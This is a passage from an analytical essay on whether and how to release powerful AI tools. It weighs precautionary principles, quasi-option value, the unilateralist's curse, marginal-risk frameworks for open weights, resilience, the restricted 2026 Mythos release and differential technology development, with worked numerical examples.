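Steel builds the comparison of dangers into the precautionary principle itself. His version has three parts to fill in: the harm that counts, how much evidence of it is enough, and the precaution to take. Two requirements of proportionality, consistency and efficiency, connect these parts. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly precaution that passes this test.

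The company might set itself the target that its assistant must not enable an untrained person to start an epidemic. It then looks for the lowest standard of evidence that supports precautions without also counting against them. With this consistency requirement, Steel in effect turns Sunstein's objection into a test that every version of the precautionary principle must pass. Requiring only that somebody can imagine the harm is too low a standard, since somebody can also imagine an epidemic that spreads because hospitals lacked the assistant. Requiring a credible mechanism and at least one worrying test result may be high enough to count against publishing the weights without also counting against restraint. If hosting with identity checks meets the target, it is more efficient than keeping the assistant private, because patients lose less.

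The economist Alan Randall adds a reason to act on weaker evidence. A precaution can produce information about a threat while protecting people from it, and the more information it is likely to produce, the less evidence a decision-maker needs before taking it. A hosted service whose operator studies suspicious requests is a precaution of this kind, whereas a ban might produce no information about the threat.

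Sunstein offered no replacement for the strong principle in 2003, but his article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposed two narrower ones. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators take special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. His reasons are that people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses and that sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The assistant would qualify because of the epidemic, whereas a tool that could at worst help a fraud ring would not. The other principle covers irreversible harm. When regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later, much as an investor pays for the right to decide later.

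### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced quasi-option value to environmental economics in 1974, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result that year. Quasi-option value is the extra value a decision-maker should give to reversible options when they are uncertain, expect to learn more and have at least one option that can't be undone. For example, a government that clears a rainforest loses every other use of it practically forever, but if it leaves the trees standing, it can still clear them later, when it knows more. Quasi-option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even someone who simply maximises expected value should count it.

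Some invented numbers show how this works for the company. Suppose the assistant is beneficial with probability 0.9, which is worth +10, and harmful with probability 0.1, which is worth −80. The company is considering publishing the weights, so it could not undo the release. Release now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = +1

and a company that compared only release with no release would go ahead.

Now suppose it can spend a year on tests first. The delay cuts the benefit from 10 to 8. If the assistant is harmful, the tests expose this with probability q and the company cancels the release. The tests raise no false alarms about a beneficial assistant. Waiting and then releasing unless the tests find a problem is worth

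0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × (1 − q) × 80 = 8q − 0.8

Waiting a year loses 1.8 in expected benefits (0.9 × 2) and saves 8q in expected harm, where q is the share of harmful tools that the tests catch. Waiting is better when 8q is greater than 1.8, which means q must exceed 0.225. A year's wait is therefore still justified if the tests miss three out of four harmful tools.

If the company expected to learn nothing, waiting would be pointless, because a late release would be worth −0.8 and never releasing would be worth 0. With q at 0.5, waiting is worth 3.2, all of it quasi-option value, because it comes from being able to respond to the test results. If q is below 0.1, a late release has negative value even after a clean result.

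The condition becomes stricter if the tests raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag a beneficial assistant as harmful one time in ten, this adds another 0.72 to the loss, and q must exceed 0.315.

A rival can also spoil the wait. Suppose that, if the tool is harmful, a competitor releases the same tool during the year with probability r. The harm then happens whatever the company's tests find. Waiting prevents it only when the tests expose the problem and no rival has moved first, so the condition for waiting becomes

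q(1 − r) > 0.225

| Chance that the tests expose the harm (q) | Release now | Wait, no rival | Wait, rival releases with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 3.2 |

Once r reaches 0.775, no test is good enough to justify waiting a year. The formula gives harm to the public the same weight whoever causes it, which is right for a company that cares about the public. A company that cared only about its own liability would ignore r and wait more readily. The formula also leaves out any benefit people would get from the rival's version of a good tool. Including that benefit would reduce the loss from waiting.

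The case for waiting in this example depends mostly on the harm being irreversible. If the company hosts the assistant and can cap the harm at 5 by switching it off at the first sign of trouble, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5. Waiting is worth at most 7.2, even with perfect tests, so the company should release at once. With these probabilities and benefits, waiting is better only if q times the size of the harm is more than 18.

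The cap of 5 is a strong assumption, though. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, from the loss of something distinctive and irreplaceable. Hosting preserves flexibility because the company can withdraw access, but the company can't take back an answer that a user has already read. If a dangerous project needed only one good answer, the harm may be close to 80 however quickly the company reacts.

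Inaction can be irreversible as well. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke give the example of greenhouse gases. If nobody cuts emissions now, the gases released will stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Similarly, a patient who dies during the year of tests can't benefit from the treatment afterwards. In the company's case, the fall from 10 to 8 has to include all such losses. If it understates them, the company will be too willing to wait.

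The result also depends heavily on the guess that 10% of such tools are harmful. At 5%, immediate release is worth 5.5, and at 15% it is worth −3.5. A company that can't tell 5% from 15% doesn't know whether immediate release is a good bet or a bad one, and Gardiner designed his conditions for that situation. Maximin ignores the probabilities. The worst result of release is −80 and the result of never releasing is 0, so maximin recommends keeping the assistant private.

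Chisholm and Clarke prefer a rule called minimax regret, because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The company works out its regret for each option, meaning how much better it could have done in hindsight, and picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. If it releases a harmful assistant, its regret is 80, and if it keeps a beneficial one private, its regret is 10. So under this rule, too, the company keeps the assistant private. But if the benefit were 100, the regret of keeping it private would rise to 100 and the company would release it, whereas under maximin it still would not.

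An economy can adopt a risky technology sector by sector instead of all at once. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2024 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but could also cause great damage through misuse. Society learns about the danger over time. In the model, it is best for few sectors to adopt the technology at first. Adoption then typically speeds up, as time without a disaster makes the danger look smaller.

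In the model, if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress makes slower adoption optimal. A more powerful tool offers greater benefits but would also do more damage if misused, which makes early information more valuable. Firms that don't bear all the damage themselves won't adopt the technology at the best pace on their own. A rule that treats all sectors alike helps but generally doesn't fully correct this, since a tool that is harmless in one sector may be dangerous in another. The model supports gradual adoption in principle, but it doesn't establish how many months the maker of a particular assistant should wait, because that depends on how large the damage could be and how quickly people would learn of it.

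### When several developers decide separately

Even if every developer reasons carefully, one of them may make a mistake and release a harmful tool. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which each of several people can take a step that affects all the others. They assume that everyone wants only the common good. If each acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best.

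Suppose five developers independently consider releasing a harmful tool, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as safe. The probability that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one releases it. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%. It rises even though each developer is as careful as before, because release depends on whoever makes the most optimistic estimate.

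If the careful company in the earlier example has four such rivals, the chance that at least one of them will release the harmful tool, r, is 0.34. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the company's own tests have a probability of at least about 0.34 of exposing the harm, up from 0.225.

Armstrong (2016) begins *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has often overestimated an item's value, since everyone else thought it was worth less. A sensible bidder allows for this by bidding below their own estimate, and a developer deciding whether to release a tool can make a similar correction. Suppose five developers independently judge 90% of both beneficial and harmful tools correctly. One of them judges a tool beneficial, then learns that the other four have examined and rejected it. These judgments are 729 times as likely if the tool is harmful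 as if it is beneficial. A developer who saw a 10% chance of harm before any of the judgments should now be almost 99% sure that the tool is harmful.

But a rival may have released nothing because it never built the tool or lacked the money to launch it, and neither reason is evidence about the tool's safety. To make the correction properly, developers need to know what their rivals considered and why they held back, but companies seldom share this with competitors.

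Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people give some weight to what the rest of the group thinks before acting alone. Schubert (2022), in an encyclopedia entry on the curse, lists three ways to do this. The group can adopt a common decision procedure, its members can deliberate together before acting, or they can follow a norm of deferring to one another. In the example, a binding majority vote would cut the chance of releasing the harmful tool from 41% to just under 1%, because three of the five would have to make the same mistake.

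The gain from voting depends on the developers making independent errors. Five developers who rely on the same flawed test will tend to be wrong together. If their errors always coincide, the chance of release is 10% whether they vote or not. So although sharing evidence has a benefit, developers who share all of it may end up with the same blind spots.

A group can also overcorrect by giving every member a veto, which lets the most pessimistic one decide. Suppose the tool is beneficial and each of the five members has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as harmful. The group then blocks a good tool 41% of the time. A majority vote avoids both extremes, but it works only if the minority accepts the result, and a developer with the weights on a laptop can still publish them after losing the vote.

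*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the more basic objection that people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good. The essay points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support their principle. This concession is serious because a rule that would have stopped many valuable reforms and inventions needs a strong defence.

Still, the historical record is weaker evidence for some tools than for others. People remember dissidents who were right better than those who were wrong. In most past cases, others could also stop or repair a bad initiative, even if slowly. Where that is true, a wrong release resembles the capped loss of 5 in the earlier example, and the freedom to act alone is probably worth having. But a long run of recoverable mistakes is poor evidence about a loss of 80 that nobody can undo. One of Schubert's examples, the introduction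 of rabbits to Australia, is more like publishing a model's weights than launching a website.

The remedies also work only on people who want to cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone involved is altruistic, to show that the problem arises even then. A company that stands to earn a great deal from being first has less reason to defer, and someone who wants to do harm has no reason to defer at all.

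### The "cannot rule out" rule

OpenAI applies a precautionary rule to its own models. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels such as High and Critical and requires particular safeguards for a model at either level. OpenAI assigns a model to a level when the company cannot rule out that the model has reached it. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* of February 2026, that programming model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, a step the company took as a precaution. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI had said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI placed the model at that level on 1 September and began a limited release two days later.

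The rule is a choice about which mistake to risk. If OpenAI overestimates how dangerous a model is, it spends money on unnecessary safeguards and turns away some legitimate users. If it underestimates the danger, it may give attackers a powerful tool. Chemical regulators make similar choices. To set a safe dose for people, toxicologists usually divide a dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100. The factor of 100 is a default they use until they have better evidence, not a claim that humans are 100 times as sensitive.

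Inside the company, the rule shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants lighter safeguards. But it is much milder than a prohibition, since a higher level usually leads to more protection and narrower access. It is closest to what Stewart calls the best-available-technology version. The February decision also shows how little evidence it takes to trigger the rule. Sunstein had suggested a gentler scale for the weak principle: weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulatory controls. OpenAI's rule starts with controls. That is reasonable if the safeguards impose a small burden compared with the damage from the attack they might prevent, and harder to defend if they keep hospitals or security teams from doing useful work.

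The rule will also become less informative as models improve. Once nearly every new model is capable enough that nobody can rule out the High level, assigning that level will no longer distinguish one model from another. An outsider who sees only that a company "cannot rule out" the High level also can't tell how well the company tested. It may have run one poor test, or fifty good tests on a very capable model.

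## The case for open release

Supporters of open release would usually rather risk releasing a harmful tool than withholding a useful one. They think secrecy prevents less harm than it seems to, because people can get most of what they need for a harmful project from other sources. They also think secrecy deprives the public of benefits that are easy to overlook.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes the benefits of models with open weights. A hospital can run such a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire their hosted models. Users can also change what the model refuses to do. With a hosted assistant, the company alone decides which questions it will help with, which gives the company considerable power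 over a tool people use to think. However, many kinds of research need the training data as well as the weights, and developers of open models generally don't see how people use them, which makes the models harder to improve.

### Public debate about a weaker technology

The developer who argued with Leake in the comments on *(draft) Cyborg software should be open (?)* (2024) had a less familiar reason to publish. People judge AI by what they see it do, mostly in an ordinary chat window. If a better interface would let the same model do far more, they are debating a weaker technology than the one that exists. The developer calls this gap "discourse lag" and defines it as the model's capability multiplied by the difference between what the best possible interface would add to a person's work with the model and what current interfaces add.

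Suppose a model has a capability of 10, in arbitrary units. The best possible interface would multiply that by 5, and the interfaces people know multiply it by 2. The lag between them is 10 × (5 − 2) = 30. If the next model has a capability of 20 and nobody improves the interfaces, the lag doubles to 60. Publishing an interface that multiplies capability by 4 would cut the lag to 20. By this formula, keeping a good interface secret does more damage as models become more capable.

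The lag matters to the developer because so much of the work to reduce AI risk consists of talking to people. Nobody will pass laws, fund research or build institutions to deal with a capability they haven't noticed. The developer expects others to design good interfaces eventually, and compares the overhang to a dam waiting to burst. Even people who use the tool for hacking might do some good by alerting the public to unknown dangers. But the developer's only goal is to reduce the risk of human extinction, and a maker who also cares about the victims of hacking would have to take the harm to them into account.

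The developer showed a draft to Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and found no good answer to its objections. Someone who sees how powerful AI is may want to build more of it. Many researchers who fully believe in the danger work on capabilities anyway, much as people smoke although they know it kills. Leake's criticisms then added to the developer's doubts. The developer later said that wider sharing brings more coordination, but that someone might make a world-ending discovery before the coordination works.

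Events since then favour Claude's objection. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, two thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast, and so do people who build it. The companies keep racing anyway because each fears losing customers, investors and researchers to the others. Public concern may still lead to laws, but it hasn't had the direct effect the developer hoped for.

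The formula also includes only one effect of a better interface. In the example, publication reduces the lag from 60 to 20 by raising what everybody, including capabilities researchers, can do with the model from 40 to 80. A maker who mainly wants to inform the public could close part of the gap by demonstrating the tool privately to legislators and journalists, without giving it to everyone. The argument for publishing the code therefore also depends on the claim that people must use a tool themselves before they take it seriously.

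### Counting only the risk that a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues offer a six-step framework for checking how much harm secrecy prevents. It assesses marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and information allow. For example, a language model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus adds little risk if those facts are already on the internet. Here an analyst applies the steps to a fraud ring that might use an openly published writing aid to compose phishing emails.

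| Step | What the analyst has to establish | The writing aid and the fraud ring |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the release, how, and with what resources | Five people with little money write tailored emails to the staff of one company |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without the release | Fraudsters already write such emails by hand or with hosted assistants |
| Existing defences | What already stops it | Spam filters, browser warnings and staff training |
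| Evidence of marginal risk | What harm the release adds, given those risks and defences | The ring saves time, but the analyst needs to know whether more emails get through and more people lose money |
| Ease of defence | How people could respond to the added risk | Filter makers can study the published aid, and the company can confirm payment requests by telephone |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could overturn the result | Filters may depend more on clumsy wording than the analyst thinks |

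In this case publication probably adds little. Kapoor and colleagues point out that existing filters catch phishing emails whether a person or an AI wrote them. The result could change if the ring's main difficulty was writing fluently in a foreign language, because the aid would remove an obstacle rather than save an hour. The analyst should also compare open publication with a hosted version. A hosted assistant would probably write the same email, since the request looks like ordinary marketing, so keeping the weights private would help little here.

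Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to examine seven studies of the dangers of open models and found six of them incomplete. Those six had not, on their own, shown that open models increased the risk to society, though their conclusions could still be right. The framework doesn't always favour publication. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in sexual images of real people made without consent. Users could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, non-experts could run the result on a laptop, and there were already victims.

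However, judging each release only against what is already available can hide a cumulative increase in risk. Suppose ten successive releases each raise a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous project by one percentage point over the previous release. Each looks acceptable, but together they add ten points. Companies have an incentive to reason this way. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. An analyst can catch the cumulative increase by also comparing each release with a fixed starting point, which Kapoor and colleagues' framework permits.

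They also acknowledge that the framework has no method for weighing the added risk against the benefits of a release, or against what people lose if the maker doesn't release, and that it can't deal with risks nobody has thought of. The last limit is serious for a thinking tool because the analyst has to name a misuse before starting. An analyst could find little added risk from phishing, plagiarism and twenty other misuses of the writing aid and still not know whether it is safe to publish. The framework is better for testing a specific concern than for showing that a tool is safe. In practice, it leaves the burden of proof with whoever raises the concern, whereas the Wingspread statement put it on the maker.

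### Stopping harm where it occurs

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse, including misuse nobody has thought of, should be put where the harm occurs instead of in the model. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) treats AI as a general-purpose technology that will spread slowly, as electricity did, and that people can keep under control. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

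Narayanan and Kapoor reason that whether a capability is harmful depends on its context, which a model often lacks. In a phishing attack, criminals search social media, choose targets, write a message and break into accounts with stolen passwords. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is inherently malicious. That is an exaggeration, since using a stolen password is not innocent, but it is true of the steps that a thinking tool would help with. If a model receives only a request for a persuasive email, it has no information about what the email is for. Training it to refuse such requests would deny honest marketers a useful service, but training it to comply would also help criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor think this limitation is inherent and that better training probably won't fix it, although refusals do make misuse somewhat harder for casual wrongdoers.

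They would rely instead on email filters, browser protections, secure operating systems and user training, and on controls over materials and equipment to guard against biological weapons. These defences don't depend on how the attacker prepared. A bank that holds unusual transfers for a day protects its customers from a fraud ring whether or not the ring used an AI assistant to write its telephone script.

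The wider aim is resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who compare it with risk analysis, precaution and liability as ways of governing a new technology. All four think risk analysis and precaution suit AI badly because its risks are so hard to identify before people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation a company might use to decide whether to wait for tests. They argue that there are no similar past events and no precise model from which to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

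The cautious makers also say that nobody can list the uses of a thinking tool, but they conclude that its maker should wait. Which conclusion is right depends on whether unforeseen uses lead to familiar kinds of harm. The bank's one-day hold covers frauds that nobody has invented yet, because they all have to end in a transfer. General preparation is better for harms like these than trying to predict every misuse. But if a tool made a new kind of harm possible, there might be no defence in place, and withholding the tool could protect people even though its maker had no idea what the harm would be.

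Narayanan and Kapoor also object that restriction concentrates powerful AI in a few companies. When many applications depend on one model, they share its weaknesses. Similarly, computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A society that has relied on keeping models secret is also badly prepared if someone steals the weights. Only researchers inside those companies would have the deep access that some safety research needs.

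Resilience works less well when a single failure is intolerable. Defences that stop 99% of attempts would be very successful against fraud. But if they stopped 99% of attempts to release a dangerous virus, ten independent attempts would still have almost a 10% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred would have a 63% chance. A tool that leads more people to try could therefore overwhelm even good defences. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about biological weapons is already widely available online and that existing controls will also work against people who use AI. Their argument supports strengthening the controls, but it doesn't show that the controls can cope with ten times as many attempts.

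Resilience also takes time to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory suggests it could take years. They expect AI to spread slowly because organisations take years to change their habits. Hospitals and town councils will presumably be just as slow to adopt new defences, while attackers don't have to wait for institutional approval. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related criticism, that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, although it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for other reasons. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists also wants stronger resilience but insists that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". It recommends delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers while defenders put AI to use. It also wants policymakers to ask whether evidence of a risk is likely to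 arrive before the harm is locked in.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open model releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They distinguish these releases from measures that would help in any future, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They advise governments to promote open releases cautiously and be ready to change course. A government that changes course can stop encouraging new releases, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

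### Whether more ability is good in general

Much of the case for openness rests on the belief that people mostly do good things with greater abilities. The blogger TsviBT defends this belief in *HIA and X-risk part 1*. HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, by which TsviBT mainly means biological enhancement. He considers reprogenetics, which would give future children genes associated with higher intelligence, the most feasible method. He asks whether gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, far beyond anything a writing assistant does for its user, would make AI more or less likely to kill everyone.

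TsviBT begins with the reversal test, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to develop for debates about enhancement. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then more intelligence would probably reduce the danger. He admits that this isn't really a proof. One could test tools similarly by asking whether worse search engines and word processors would make the world safer, and few people would say yes.

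TsviBT argues that if only a few people can use a powerful technology, they may use it to escape society's rules, or start to behave badly because they have it. If everyone can use it, the majority who disapprove of dangerous projects also become better at restraining the minority who pursue them. This is a good objection to Kees and Janus's proposal to reserve a tool for a small private group.

TsviBT also thinks that good results need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but only a surgeon knows where to cut and what to do next. People trying to build dangerous AI can fail many times and learn from each failure. Those trying to build a safe superintelligence may get only one attempt, so they can't rely on trial and error and have to think harder. He concludes that greater intelligence helps them more.

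The same facts also support caution. If causing harm takes less understanding than solving alignment, a modest tool may make a harmful project possible while leaving alignment far from solved. And if a mistake allows no second attempt, the people working on alignment need the extra ability before those who might cause the disaster, but open release gives no control over who gets it first.

TsviBT allows that there are exceptions to the rule that empowerment is good, such as people who sell cigarettes or research AI capabilities. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he lists many ways in which enhancement could increase the danger, including these:

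- Speculative AI research depends heavily on difficult ideas, so it would gain a lot from greater intelligence, and it is hard to regulate because people can do it on ordinary computers.
- Regulation depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, which greater intelligence would speed up less.
- Capabilities researchers can divide their work among many people, while alignment researchers must often solve one problem before they can start on the next.
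- Society's ways of restraining dangerous research suit people as they are now, and rapid change could leave them behind.
- People could become more capable without becoming wiser, like a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

TsviBT doesn't believe all of these reasons as he states them, but some give him "real pause". The point about society's restraints is a direct answer to the reversal test, because it gives a reason why the present level of ability might be the safest. A commenter adds that millions of very intelligent people have now heard about AI, but almost none work on its dangers. TsviBT replies that his view now probably depends most on how much strategic competence enhanced people would have.

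TsviBT's argument is weaker when applied to software. Genetically enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up, giving society some time to adjust, while a published tool can spread in days. Greater intelligence, as he defines it, could include better judgment, whereas a drafting aid may only produce better drafts. His case for open access is also weaker for software. He thinks wide access helps the majority restrain the minority, and he also thinks restricting who may have more intelligent children is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. A maker who limits an app to a few hundred testers faces less severe versions of both problems. He also concedes that a restricted form of enhancement might be easier to defend as a way of reducing the danger from AI.

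### Responses to the restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of releasing it to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier, 2026) reports that it had found thousands of them, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. It had also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. In the title of a 7 April post, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction, known as Project Glasswing, "sounds necessary to me".

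The restriction of Mythos was a test for supporters of openness, since Kapoor and colleagues had used automated searches for software flaws as their example of low marginal risk in 2024. But they had explicitly assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools than attackers, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between the two. By restricting Mythos, Anthropic gave defenders the better access that the 2024 analysis had assumed. Publishing the weights immediately would have given attackers the same tool at the same time.

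Kapoor and Narayanan responded in May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They called efforts like Project Glasswing "important but insufficient" and accepted that restricted access might help in the short run, but did not expect it to help for long, since open models were only months behind the most capable closed ones. By July, Willison had described Kimi K3, an open-weight model, as a match for the leading proprietary models.

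Kapoor and Narayanan mainly criticize government control over what companies may release. They consider this control harder to justify when the harm is only anticipated, when the burden falls on toolmakers instead of criminals, and when officials bypass the normal legislative process. They object much less to voluntary testing before release, because it could give defenders time to prepare. They recall that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it, and later relented. Encryption now protects online banking. They also point to fuzzers, which find flaws by feeding software unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long outperformed people at this, anyone can download them, and they have become a core tool for defenders.

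The comparison with fuzzers helps only if defenders can repair flaws about as fast as attackers can find them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck, because models like Mythos find so many. In October, Zvi reports in *AI #191*, a leak revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, a day before the fix was due. Website owners everywhere had to rush to respond. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say the transition won't be smooth by default and that schools, hospitals and small government agencies are at real risk.

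In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organisation that will study how society can adapt to advanced AI. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they want resilience, now the most neglected defence, to become central. They write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become a goal in itself. That leaves room for a short delay if defenders use it well.

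So far governments have done little with the time they had. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. They conclude that the United States should get better at ordinary policymaking. Until it does, a maker who releases a powerful tool because society can prepare for it is relying on preparations that, by Kapoor and Narayanan's own account, have hardly begun.

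## The case for protective uses first and wider access in stages

A maker who doubts that society is ready for a powerful tool can first use it to help society prepare. A software company could use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers can get the model, and a health agency could use an assistant to plan for epidemics before the public has access. People who favour this approach expect most tools to become widely available eventually, so they care less about whether a tool is released than about who gets it first and what protection is in place before everyone else does.

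### Changing the order of inventions

Differential development means speeding up protective technologies relative to the dangerous ones they guard against. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, use low-emission energy as a model. Making solar panels cheap ten years sooner prevents a good deal of pollution without asking anyone to give up electricity. Sandbrink and colleagues suggest treating other risks the same way, by delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and prioritizing safety, defensive and substitute technologies.

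For the biology assistant in the earlier example, a safety technology would be a filter that catches requests for help with dangerous viruses. A defensive technology, such as a network that tests sewage for new pathogens, would work outside the assistant. A substitute would give hospitals most of the benefit with less danger, perhaps an assistant with detailed information about cancer but very little about virology.

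The strategy is much older than its name. Sandbrink and colleagues credit the concept to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, but Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, finds an early case in the Mohists, a Chinese philosophical school of the Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states, and taught threatened cities to defend themselves so that aggressive war would become impractical.

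Differential development works only if people can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and can change whether it arrives before or after others. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They offer the approach as a source of options for wider discussion, not as a complete way of governing innovation. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same proposal under a new name. Anticipating the effects of a thinking tool is hard because nobody can list all its uses. But its maker may still identify them early by watching a small group of users, which is the reason for releasing in stages.

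In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to accelerate technologies that favour defence over attack, on the condition that this doesn't give more control to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket air testers are updated to recognise the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and hospitals expect published instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. Widespread air filtering has already cut transmission. The outbreak disappears in two months, although only about 60% of people follow the basic advice.

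Buterin wants more tools that are naturally better at building and protecting than at destroying. An air tester is one example, since hardly anyone could use it to hurt people. A literature assistant isn't naturally protective in this way, because it summarises the same studies for a charity and a fraud ring. Its maker can't make it protective by design alone, and so has to think about who gets it and when.

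The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argued that society could build all these defences if it had fifty years to prepare, but that if powerful AI is three years away, people also have to slow down the dangerous work. Buterin replies that he would start with legal liability, above all for users, because the user decides what to do with an AI. He thinks this would encourage companies to build "mecha suits for the human mind" instead of AI systems that act for themselves. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. Accelerating defence is a much less complete strategy if it needs such an emergency measure as a backup.

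### Forethought's protective tools

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies differential development to AI itself. Forethought considers rapid AI progress the greatest source of existential risk, but thinks some uses of AI could help people deal with that risk. The paper sorts the most promising uses into three groups.

| Group | What the tools would do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
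| Epistemic | Help people see problems coming and decide what to do | Forecasting, fact-checking, help with philosophical questions |
| Coordination | Help groups reach agreements and keep them | Automated negotiation, treaty verification, monitoring that respects privacy |
| Risk-targeted | Reduce one particular danger | Automated alignment research, better information security, detection of new pathogens |

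Several methods could make these tools available sooner. People can collect the data a tool needs, such as a record of other people's mistakes for an assistant that warns decision-makers about mistakes. They can write tests for the task, because developers tend to improve what they can measure. They can also build scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it do a particular job, even if the next generation of models will make that software obsolete. Companies and governments can spend more computing power on protective research. Some tools mainly lack a usable interface, a trusted brand or good privacy protection, which people can supply without improving the AI.

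Companies will build the obviously profitable tools anyway, so Forethought thinks outside help might bring those forward by a few weeks or months. Help with tools that the market neglects might gain more time, perhaps many months or even years, but Forethought doesn't expect anyone to bring an important tool forward by decades. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) also warns that an early investment may displace work that others would have done, or become irrelevant when AI systems change.

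Even so, Forethought argues that a small gain in time could reverse the order in which a dangerous capability and the protection against it arrive. This is more likely when the two would have arrived close together. Suppose the protection is equally likely to arrive at any time from a year before the capability to a year after it. The protection then has a 50% chance of arriving first, and bringing it forward by three months raises that chance to 62.5%. If the range is five years either way, the same three months raise the chance only to 52.5%.

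Speeding up a protective tool may also speed up AI in general, an objection Forethought addresses in an appendix. Forethought considers automated negotiation peripheral to AI progress. A successful negotiation tool might attract investment to AI through publicity, but it might also draw talented people away from other AI work, and Forethought expects the net effect on timing to be very small. Automated alignment research is different, because methods that automate one kind of research may help automate another. For such a tool, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having it earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole arrived later.

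The example can include this side effect. In each case below, people bring the protective tool forward by three months.

| Side effect of the work | Chance that protection comes first, gap up to one year | Chance that protection comes first, gap up to five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| The danger arrives one month sooner | 58.3% | 51.7% |
| The danger arrives four months sooner | 45.8% | 49.2% |

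The work helps as long as it brings the protection forward by more than it brings the danger forward. Bringing the danger forward also leaves people less time for everything else they need to do before it arrives, which Forethought's comparison includes but these figures leave out. The figures also assume that a tool protects people from the day it exists. If a health agency takes a year to adopt a pathogen detector, work on adoption could matter more than shortening the detector's development by another three months.

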